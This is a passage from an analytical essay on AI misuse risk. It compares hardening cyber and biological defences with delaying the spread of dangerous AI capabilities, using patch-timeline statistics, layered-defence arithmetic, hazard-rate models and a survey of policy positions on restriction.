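Attackers often exploit a flaw before a fix exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its fix came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 the average was 63 days after the fix. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used long before anyone else knew of them can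 lower the figure a lot.

Organisations are also slow to install fixes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers have already used, down from 38%.

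Patching got slower mainly because there was more of it to do. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses the patching records that the security company Qualys supplied for the study. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and the number of records for listed flaws rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organisations closed more records than ever in 2025, but 35% were still open four weeks after the flaw was added to the list, compared with 27% the year before. The median time to close a record stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because it counts a flaw as fully patched only once an organisation has fixed it on every machine.

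Abbasi repeats the Verizon study's suggestion that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit organisations can't pass while people have to review and schedule every change. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the records do show little lasting gain in speed over three years of extra tools and pressure.

Governments can order faster repairs. In June 2026 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, lists the criteria: the system is exposed, attackers are already using the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control. Agencies can fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet, according to Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three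 days as AI threats rise*. Disconnecting a system works even when no fix exists. To make the deadline achievable, CISA (2026) lets agencies fix less dangerous flaws later.

Even perfect patching would leave most routes open. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to software flaws. The rest began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords, and some attackers who can't find an unpatched flaw will switch to these methods.

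Containing a breach depends on noticing it. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers. Criminals need much less time. Often one group breaks in and passes the access to another, which demands a ransom. The median time for this handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Ransom gangs now also delete backups, so Kutscher recommends keeping backups apart from the main network, in a form nobody can alter.

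### How long biological defences take

Screening DNA orders is the fastest biological defence, since a company can check an order before making anything. Nouri proposes using AI models to compare every requested sequence with a constantly updated database of pathogen fragments and stop production if there is a match. But screening by companies with 80% of the market would stop fewer than 80% of attackers, because attackers who know which companies don't screen can order from them. Screening also does nothing against someone who grows a pathogen from a natural sample.

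If a pathogen gets out, early detection leaves more time for every later measure. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, Chinese authorities reported a cluster of cases on 31 December, and scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. When cases double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. Testing sewage and airport wastewater could help, because infected people shed many pathogens before they see a doctor.

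Vaccines take much longer. The first volunteer received an experimental COVID-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after the genome came out, but Britain didn't authorise the first vaccine that had completed a large trial until 2 December. The US government alone spent well over $10 billion to speed up the work. Several governments have since adopted a target of developing a vaccine within 100 days in the next pandemic. In that time, an outbreak that began with one person and doubled every three days could, in principle, infect everyone on Earth, so other measures would have to slow the spread before even a very fast vaccine was ready.

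Respirators and air cleaning can protect people from an airborne pathogen even if no one knows what it is. Under US workplace rules, a well-fitted N95 respirator counts as reducing the particles its wearer breathes in by a factor of ten. If a reusable respirator costs $30, a stockpile for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Workers could put the respirators on as soon as they received them, instead of waiting for factories to make more, as many hospitals had to in 2020.

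Air cleaners remove the particles that infected people breathe out. If ventilation replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour, a filter that cleans the equivalent of four more roomfuls an hour will reduce the concentration of virus to about a third of what it was. At $300 per filter, equipping a million classrooms would cost $300 million, plus electricity and replacements. Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes, but the evidence on how many infections this prevents is much weaker, because people also catch diseases at home and at close range.

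Measures that can't stop an outbreak alone can stop it together. If each infected person infects three others, respirators that halve transmission lower this to 1.5, and air cleaning that cuts transmission by 40% lowers it to 1.8. With either measure alone, the outbreak keeps growing. With both, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would have about 58,000 new cases with respirators alone and about 350 with both.

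Software defenders have an advantage over biological defenders because copying a fix costs almost nothing and a patched flaw stays patched. Biological defences cost money for every person or room they protect, and many wear out. But a respirator works against many pathogens, while a patch usually fixes one flaw.

### How layers multiply

If three independent layers of defence each stop 80% of attacks, 0.8% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through all three. This is why security engineers often prefer several modest defences to a single very good one.

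The multiplication fails if the layers share a weakness. Suppose 5% of attacks use a method that defeats every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator's account. Each layer, tested alone, still stops 80% of attacks.

| Layers | Attacks that get through if layers are independent | Attacks that get through with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
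| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

With three layers, almost seven times as many attacks get through as would without the shared weakness. Adding more layers hardly helps, because the 5% get through however many there are. The defender would do better to spend the money protecting the administrator's account.

Kutscher describes a real example of a shared weakness. Many companies run dozens of virtual computers on one physical machine, under a program called a hypervisor. Each virtual computer may have its own security software, but an attacker who controls the hypervisor can disable them all at once. Defensive software can also be a shared weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

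The number of attempts matters as well. If each of n independent layers fails with probability p, one attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds as

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If each of n layers lets through a fraction p of the attempts that reach it, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is close to N × p^n when that chance is small. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but each new layer multiplies it by p, so defenders can offset a huge increase in attempts with a few more layers. If each layer stops 80% of the attempts that reach it, nine layers keep the chance of any success below 1% against 10,000 attempts, and thirteen do the same against ten million.

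Lohn points out that computer worms and other automated attacks usually repeat one method, so they tend to all succeed or all fail against a given target. AI could vary the method, making the attempts more independent and a large number of them more dangerous. The formula also assumes that the defences are independent. With the 5% shared weakness, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be above 99%, no matter how many layers there were.

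Attackers can also learn, so in another of Lohn's models a layer stays broken once an attacker gets through it. The defender has to notice the attacker before every layer is broken, and then repairs them. If there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 attackers succeeds. Doubling the chance of noticing to 10% cuts this to about one in 100 million. The long stays in Mandiant's espionage cases suggest that the best attackers are much harder to notice than the model assumes.

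### Why more effort can help attackers first

AI gives both attackers and defenders better tools. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides put in more effort, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later.

Their model of software has N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, where neither number can exceed N. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

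A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens with 100 flaws when both sides find equally many.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, better tools leave the attacker with fewer, because the defender has already found most of the same ones. But an attacker may need only one, and the expected number of usable flaws doesn't fall to one until the defender has found 99% of all the flaws.

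Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers one point of attack must be able to stop attacks there. With enough effort, the defender must be able to cover every point. When the defender makes less effort, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack must fail if the defender stops it at every point and do real damage if it gets through at one.

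For software, the first condition fails when owners don't install fixes. If both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws, they will have about 81 in common. In the model, those are harmless to the defender, but if a third of machines are still unpatched a month later, the attacker can use all 81 against those machines. Defenders must also find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find similar flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap helps the defender because it leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about.

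Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time, ten missiles lead to two hits on average, and a thousand lead to 200. Enough interceptors to cover every path would change this, but they would get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later work. Biology may favour attackers for longer, because an attacker needs only one agent that works, while a defender may need a treatment that is safe for billions of people. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It also cautions that developing AI for defence can speed up attacks,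 because both use the same knowledge.

Better tools also protect only the organisations that use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the software result assumes companies will invest in defence. If attackers double their effort and a small company does nothing, that company never reaches the later stage that favours defenders.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall, because the goal is to help defenders in either case. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between defensive projects, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to restrict a model, since the harm from letting the model spread depends on how well the defences will work.

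### Why defences might never catch up

Sotos gives several reasons to doubt the objection that defenders will eventually find a way to counter any technology that could end civilisation.

One limit of hardening is that a new attack can follow every defence. If a million different biological attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, people will be vulnerable to something for a million years, even though defenders eventually counter every attack. Influenza A alone has about 12 trillion possible variants with three changes to its genetic code, although Sotos accepts that few of them would behave differently.

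This reasoning is strongest for vaccines and drugs, which are often specific to one pathogen. It is weaker for respirators, air filters and food reserves, which would help against many of the million attacks without a year of new work on each. These general defences reduce the number of attacks that would still work, but an attacker could move on to one they don't stop, such as a pathogen spread by insects.

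Defenders also need time to respond. Sotos notes that unless people can be vaccinated in advance, someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, all before the disease takes hold. If each of these seven steps has a 90% chance of succeeding in time, the chance that all seven do is only 48%.

Defenders can improve these odds by making several attempts at each step, as governments did when they paid for several COVID-19 vaccines at once. With two independent attempts at every step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 93% of the time. Defenders can also gain time by slowing the spread. Both measures require preparation, because nobody can build a second vaccine factory in the first weeks of an outbreak.

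Even a finished defence is useless if leaders decide too late to use it. Sotos adds that attackers could target the decision-making. Letting all citizens keep a remedy at home and decide when to take it would avoid the delay, but Sotos thinks this would need more trust than any government has yet shown in its people.

Some defences need no decision in a crisis. An air filter that is always on works before anyone knows about an outbreak, and many computers install updates automatically. Leaders decide on these defences at a quieter time, when they can think more carefully but have less reason to spend the money. Automatic updates also bring back the shared weakness, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

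Sotos argues that a defence against some attacks may be impossible in principle. Cooper had earlier applied a theorem about computer viruses to biology, where it implies that no medical treatment could stop every possible piece of self-replicating biological code. Sotos is unsure whether the theorem strictly applies there. Even if it does, it rules out only a perfect defence. A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks cuts the hazard rate a thousandfold, which would help a great deal over the next fifty years, though it can't guarantee survival over a million.

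### Where hardening stops

Some systems never get the fix. In the Qualys records, 9% of the cases, about 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon. Old industrial equipment may have no supplier left to write a patch, and its owner may be unable to stop the plant to install one. Many network devices, such as routers, can't run ordinary security software at all. In some of Mandiant's cases, attackers stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which many companies keep activity records.

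If a defender patches 91% of machines, an attacker who picks one at random has a 9% chance of hitting an unpatched one, but an attacker who uses AI to scan them all can go straight to the unpatched ones. The benefit of patching then depends on which machines are left unpatched. An old office printer matters less than the controls of a dam, so disconnecting or replacing a few critical systems may do more good than patching thousands of others.

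Protection also differs between countries. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received a COVID-19 vaccine, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

Cost limits hardening even in rich countries, because the defender has to protect every important target while the attacker can choose one. Protecting 50,000 water companies at $100,000 each would cost $5 billion, and many of them are too small to employ a security specialist. Nouri therefore wants governments to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested tools and instructions for using them. Lohn notes that each extra defence can also slow down work and annoy the people who have to use it.

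Shared weaknesses, unpatched machines and targets that nobody can afford to protect limit how far hardening can lower an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example, 10,000 holders make ten attempts a year between them, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Hardening that cuts this chance tenfold lowers the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. If one attempt in 100,000 will succeed whatever defenders do, they can't lower the chance any further. If the number of holders then grows to a million and the number of attempts per holder stays the same, the hazard rate rises to 1% a year, ten times what it was before the hardening.

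## Which option lowers total risk more at different speeds of cost decline

As AI gets cheaper, more people hold a dangerous capability, while improving defences make each attempt less likely to succeed. Total risk depends on which change is faster.

Let h₀ be the hazard rate today, g the rate at which the number of holders grows, and d the rate at which hardening lowers the success chance. Both are continuous rates, so a g of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the number of holders doubles every year. If each holder keeps making attempts equally often, the hazard rate after t years is

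h(t) = h₀ × e^((g − d)t)

The cumulative exposure over T years is the integral of this rate:

H(T) = h₀ × (e^((g − d)T) − 1) / (g − d)

If g is larger than d, exposure grows ever faster. If the two are equal, the hazard rate stays at h₀ and exposure is h₀T, which also grows without limit. Only if d is larger than g does the exponential term shrink towards zero. The exposure over all future time is then finite:

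h₀ / (d − g)

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and the number of holders doubles every year. If defenders cut the success chance threefold every year, d − g is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Total future exposure is 0.025, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is 2.4%. If defenders cut the success chance only 2.1-fold every year, the chance of a catastrophe is 19%. If they cut it 1.9-fold, the hazard rate rises by about 5% a year and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

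*Survival Strategies* (2008) has a version of this result that counts in whole years. If each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the year before, the total future risk equals 1/(1 − b) years of risk at the first year's level. If b is 0.6, that is two and a half years. b would be 0.6 if the number of holders doubled every year and the chance of success fell each year to 30% of what it was the year before.

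A falling hazard rate does not guarantee long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate summed over time is finite, and that a rate proportional to 1/t does not meet this condition. If the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

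They also show that total exposure can go from finite to infinite when only the dangerous factor speeds up. In their example, the hazard rate is the product of a technology level that raises risk and a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², with t in years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total exposure equals two years at the starting hazard rate. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total exposure is infinite, even though safety improves as fast as before.

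### Growth without hardening

Setting d to zero gives the exposure when the number of holders grows and defences stay the same:

H(T) = h₀ × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

Sotos derived this formula for a growing E and a way to convert results from the constant-rate model. An exposure that takes y years to build up with a constant number of holders takes only ln(1 + gy)/g years if that number grows at a yearly rate g. For example, growth of 1% a year shortens the median time to catastrophe from 600 years to just under 200.

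Since Sotos's E already allows for defences, g − d can also take the place of g in the formula.

Sotos warns that the formula gives nonsensical results over even moderately long periods, because it sets no limit on the number of holders.

Once that number reaches its ceiling, g is zero, and any steady improvement in defences keeps the remaining exposure finite, though it may still be large. If the hazard rate at the ceiling is 10% a year and defenders halve attackers' chance of success every two years, the remaining exposure is 0.29, which means a 25% chance of catastrophe.

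### What a delay is worth

If the number of holders grows exponentially at rate g, a restriction that delays growth by t years divides the number of holders at any later time by e^(gt), for as long as growth lasts. This has the same effect as permanently keeping out a fixed share of would-be holders.

| Length of delay | Holders kept out at 13-fold yearly growth | Holders kept out at twofold yearly growth |
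|---|---|---|
| One month | 19% | 6% |
| Six months | 72% | 29% |
| Two years | 99.4% | 75% |

This benefit ends once the number of holders reaches its ceiling. If a million people will eventually hold the capability, earlier restriction no longer affects the hazard rate once they all have it, whether that happens in 2030 or 2032. Hardening that makes attacks ten times less likely to succeed still divides the hazard rate by ten in every later year, provided that defenders maintain it.

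Over a fixed period of T years, the exposure with a delay is easy to work out. The society spends t extra years at the starting hazard rate and then goes through only the first T − t years of the original curve:

H with delay = h₀t + H(T − t)

The delay effectively removes the last t years of the period, which are the most dangerous years if the number of holders is growing.

### A ten-year example

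The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. In a society, 100 people hold the capability at the start, and at most a million ever could. Each holder has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The hazard rate is therefore 0.001% a year at the start and 10% a year with a million holders.

The government can delay growth in the number of holders by two years. It can also pay for hardening that takes effect all at once at the end of the fifth year and cuts every attempt's chance of success to a tenth.

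Suppose first that the number of holders grows 13-fold a year, so g is ln 13, or 2.565. The number must grow 10,000-fold to reach the ceiling, which takes ln 10,000 / 2.565 = 3.59 years. It is easiest to count exposure in holder-years and then multiply by one in ten million.

- **No action.** The growth phase contributes (1,000,000 − 100) / 2.565, or 0.39 million holder-years. The remaining 6.41 years at the ceiling contribute 6.41 million. The total of 6.80 million gives an exposure of 0.68 and a 49% chance of catastrophe.
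- **Two-year delay.** This removes two years at the ceiling and adds two years with 100 holders. The total falls to 4.80 million holder-years, and the chance of catastrophe to 38%.
- **Hardening.** There are 1.80 million holder-years before the defences are ready. The 5 million afterwards carry a tenth of the risk, so they count as 0.5 million. The total is equivalent to 2.30 million, and the chance is 21%.
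- **Both.** The number of holders now reaches the ceiling after 5.59 years, so there are only 0.09 million holder-years before the defences are ready. The 4.71 million afterwards count as 0.47 million. The total is equivalent to 0.56 million, and the chance is 5.4%.

If the number of holders doubled each year, it would take more than 13 years to reach the ceiling. With no action, the exposure over ten years is 100 × (2^10 − 1) / 0.693 = 148,000 holder-years, which gives a 1.5% chance of catastrophe. The same steps give the rest of the table.

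| Yearly growth in holders | No action | Two-year delay | Tenfold hardening after year five | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 49% | 38% | 21% | 5.4% |
| 3-fold | 22% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 0.62% |
| 2-fold | 1.5% | 0.37% | 0.19% | 0.05% |

If α is 1, these growth rates match the yearly price falls estimated by Roodman and Bye (13-fold), Gundlach and colleagues (threefold, from better algorithms alone) and Zhu (twofold). If α is 0.5, the number of holders grows only 3.6-fold a year when the price falls 13-fold, so the middle row fits better.

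Hardening leaves about half as much exposure as the delay at all three speeds of cost decline. The speed therefore does not by itself change the ranking here, but it greatly affects the total risk and what the two measures achieve together.

At twofold growth, the delay alone leaves 25% of the original exposure and hardening alone leaves 13%. Doing both leaves 3.2%, which is the product of the two. At 13-fold growth, the delay alone leaves 71% and hardening alone leaves 34%. The product is 24%, but doing both leaves only 8% of the original exposure.

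The extra benefit arises because the delay moves the point at which the number of holders reaches a million from about 17 months before the defences are ready to seven months after. This removes almost all of the period in which a million people could attack an unprepared society.

This benefit depends on the ceiling as well as on fast growth. Without a ceiling, most of the exposure would come at the end of the ten years whatever the government did, and the two effects would simply multiply. The delay also helps less if the defences are ready early. If they are ready after three years, the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe at 13-fold growth from 7.3% to 4.7%.

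### Why delay is worth more and harder to get

When costs fall fast, each month of delay keeps out a larger share of the holders who would otherwise have gained access, but that month is also harder to achieve. To delay growth in the number of holders by two years through price alone, a government would have to make access 169 times as expensive if costs fall 13-fold each year, but only four times as expensive if they halve each year.

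While growth lasts, a given price rise keeps out the same share of holders however fast costs fall. The delay is shorter when costs fall 13-fold than when they fall twofold, but each month of it keeps out a larger share, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The ceiling is why restrictions that raise the price of dangerous AI reduce risk by a smaller proportion when costs fall quickly, which is also when the risk is highest. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a 100-fold price rise delays access by 1.8 years and lowers the ten-year chance of catastrophe from 49% to 39%. If costs halve each year, the same price rise delays access by 6.6 years and lowers the chance from 1.5% to 0.02%.

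Keeping a model's weights secret for a set time avoids part of this problem, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Rapidly falling costs increase the number of developers as well as users. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the capability.

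An agreed delay can also become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both countries keep buying chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a rival that secretly resumes work can catch up. In the model, catching up would take 12 months from the start of the pause, but under six months from the two-year mark.

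The other country therefore has less time to notice and respond, and needs closer monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after month 18.9 this monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from the agreement. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it would not be worth making if monitoring cost twice as much.

Gan took the inputs from a scenario rather than estimating them, so the dates mean little by themselves. The pause also concerns countries racing to build AI, not thousands of people misusing it. But the mechanism applies to any restriction that stops people from using computing power without stopping them from accumulating it. In the ten-year example, growth resumed at its old speed after a two-year delay. If would-be developers spend those two years buying chips, growth may be faster once the restriction ends, which would make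 the delay worth less than the table shows.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps growth at 13-fold a year.

| Assumption | No action | Two-year delay | Tenfold hardening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 49% | 38% | 21% | 5.4% |
| Hardening is ready at once | 49% | 38% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Hardening never works | 49% | 38% | 49% | 38% |
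| The danger ends after five years | 16% | 0.9% | 16% | 0.9% |
| The danger lasts twenty years | 81% | 77% | 28% | 14% |
| At most 10,000 holders | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.41% | 0.21% |

The ranking flips in two of these cases: when hardening fails, and when the danger ends before hardening can do much.

Delaying defences by three years adds little risk because few people hold the capability during that time, but longer delays add much more. The chance of catastrophe is 6.6% if defences are ready immediately, 7.3% if they take three years, 21% if they take five and 34% if they take seven. Once a million people hold the capability, each further year without defences adds about as much exposure as nine years with them.

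*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a ten-year model where AI helps states build nuclear weapons in secret while other technology gets better at detecting them. The expected number of undetected attempts rises steeply if major detector upgrades come after about the third year. The model treats attempts as independent events, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic for decisions about nuclear weapons.

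Even late defences beat the two-year delay if they arrive within about 7.8 years, and they don't need to cut an attack's chance of success tenfold. Hardening after year five matches the delay if it lowers that chance by 40% at 13-fold growth, or by 77% at twofold growth.

A government rarely knows in advance whether hardening will work. Suppose hardening either achieves the full tenfold cut or does nothing. At 13-fold growth, it is the better choice if the probability that it works is above 39%. At twofold growth, that probability has to be above 86%. The speed of cost decline therefore matters to a government that can fund only one of the two options and doubts its defences. Slow decline favours the delay, because a delay is then close to a lasting cut in the number of holders, whereas under fast decline the holders soon arrive anyway.

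A society might expect the danger to end at a known time, such as when it finishes replacing all its vulnerable software. The delay then removes the final years of danger, which are the most dangerous. If the danger ends after five years, a two-year delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 16% to 0.9%, while defences that are ready only at the end of those five years don't reduce it. The delay lowers risk more than hardening does if the danger ends within about 7.2 years.

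Delaying attacks by two years shortens the dangerous period only if the date when defenders replace the software doesn't depend on the delay. If they start replacing it only when attacks begin, the delay also postpones the replacement, and society goes through the same dangerous years two years later.

A single delay matters less the longer the danger lasts. Over twenty years, the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, because it removes only two years at the ceiling, while hardening lowers it by 53 points.

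With a ceiling of 10,000 holders instead of a million, the chance of catastrophe is below 1% even if the government does nothing. Hardening still lowers the risk more than the delay does, but by a smaller margin, because the number of holders reaches the ceiling after only 1.8 years and a larger share of the exposure comes before the defences are ready.

A restriction that permanently lowers the ceiling on the number of holders is much more valuable than one that only delays growth. If it kept the number below 100,000 for good, the ten-year chance would be 7.4%, which is far better than tenfold hardening after year five and nearly as good as tenfold hardening on the first day. A permanent restriction would reverse the ranking too, but a government would have to keep it working, for as long as the danger lasts, against everyone who might publish a model.

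A higher chance that each holder causes a catastrophe multiplies the exposure in every column equally, so it can't change the ranking, but it can change what is worth doing. If each holder's yearly chance were one in a million, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.9% with no action, 99.2% with the delay, 90% with hardening and 43% with both, so neither measure alone would be likely to prevent one.

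Defences rarely improve all at once. If the success chance falls steadily from the first day and reaches a tenth of its original value after five years, the chance of catastrophe is 7.6%, compared with 21% if the whole improvement comes at the end. By the time there are a million holders, gradual hardening has already cut the success chance about fivefold. But the success chance falls at a rate (d) of only 0.46 a year, far below the 2.565 a year at which the number of holders grows (g), so the hazard rate still rises until the number of holders reaches its ceiling. Defenders who can't keep pace with this growth can still prevent most of the damage if it stops and they continue hardening targets.

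### When a delay also slows the defenders

All these figures assume that defenders work as fast during a delay as they would without one. If the restriction also postpones hardening by two years, for example because the people who repair software can't use the best models, the defences are ready after year seven instead of year five. At 13-fold growth, the chance of catastrophe is then 19%. That is only slightly below the 21% from hardening alone, and well above the 5.4% from combining restriction with hardening that stays on schedule.

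Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general argument against slowing technology down. If the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, a society has to pass through every dangerous level to reach a safe one. Moving faster means spending less time at each level, while stopping at a dangerous level forever makes a catastrophe certain. A sudden leap forward removes the time the society would have spent at the levels in between, which lowers total exposure even if the hazard rate jumps for a while.

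In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth brings safer technology sooner and makes societies richer, and so more willing to pay for safety.

The argument applies to speeding up or slowing down everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that delaying a dangerous technology while supporting a protective one may lower risk more than changing the speed of both. Keeping a capability from most people while vetted defenders use it is an attempt to do this, and in the formula it lowers g without lowering d. A restriction that lowered both by the same amount would leave g − d, and therefore the hazard curve, unchanged.

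How long a delay has to be also depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates this for the risk of losing control of AI. In the scenario, the most advanced model is about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all available computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months. The regulator can allow at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months is not enough.

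Nobody has measured how productive such research is, or how productive research on most other defences against misuse is, but the same method applies. Tenfold hardening means halving the success chance 3.3 times, so doing it in five years requires one halving every 18 months. At 13-fold growth, the number of holders reaches a million in 3.6 years. By then, defenders working at that pace have completed about 2.4 halvings, and a two-year delay gives them time to finish. If each halving took three years instead, tenfold hardening would take ten years, and the delay would have to last more than six.

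## Arguments for lasting restriction, for resilience, and for restriction as a delay

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as they do with plutonium. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put the effort into defences. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner favours short delays that give defenders time to prepare. All take AI misuse seriously but disagree about how well defences can work and how long anyone can stop a capability from spreading.

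### Lasting restriction

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that AI will let small groups carry out attacks that once required a state. Their two main concerns are biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure, where they say attackers have the advantage. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure, and power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years.

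Some supporters of restriction argue that a technology should spread freely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They also think governments can enforce this limit, because export controls have helped to make nuclear, chemical and biological disasters rare.

Besides controls on chips, weights and AI services, they want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They want security measures that stop terrorists, as well as employees who believe every model should be public, but they don't expect to keep secrets from a superpower. They note that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive talent abroad.

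The main difficulty with restriction is that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark results, which supports controls on companies building the most advanced models. But Toner objects that chip controls are useless against someone who stacks eight chips in a basement, and eight chips can do more every year.

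Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense against malicious use" but gives policymakers time to build resilience. They set no end date for the restrictions.

### A world with no adequate defence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general argument for permanent control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Physicists would have drawn one if they had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

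Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

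In one of the scenarios, which resembles the fears about AI and biology, five people with some skill work for a year and make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. If the same effort produced one small nuclear bomb instead, most cities might survive.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause such destruction would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. This is less than the halving of the hazard rate described earlier because the size of the danger is uncertain. Suppose the number of hostile people needed for devastation could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the actual number of hostile people lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which changes the outcome in only 5 to 10% of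 cases. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of holders or the chance of success, so a world this vulnerable would need very large improvements.

Bostrom leaves open whether we live in such a world, and says that a vulnerability closes once people can afford technology that limits the damage. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

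The premise that defence is impossible looks plausible for some attacks but weak for others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield despite heavy spending. But they accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. In biology, respirators and air filters would help against many unknown pathogens.

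Control also has to be nearly perfect if a single successful attack could end civilisation. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive that if each attack destroyed only a city. A defence that stopped 99.9% of attempts would also let eight succeed, so the lack of a perfect defence is a reason to prefer policing only if policing can stop a larger share of attempts.

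### What permanent control would cost

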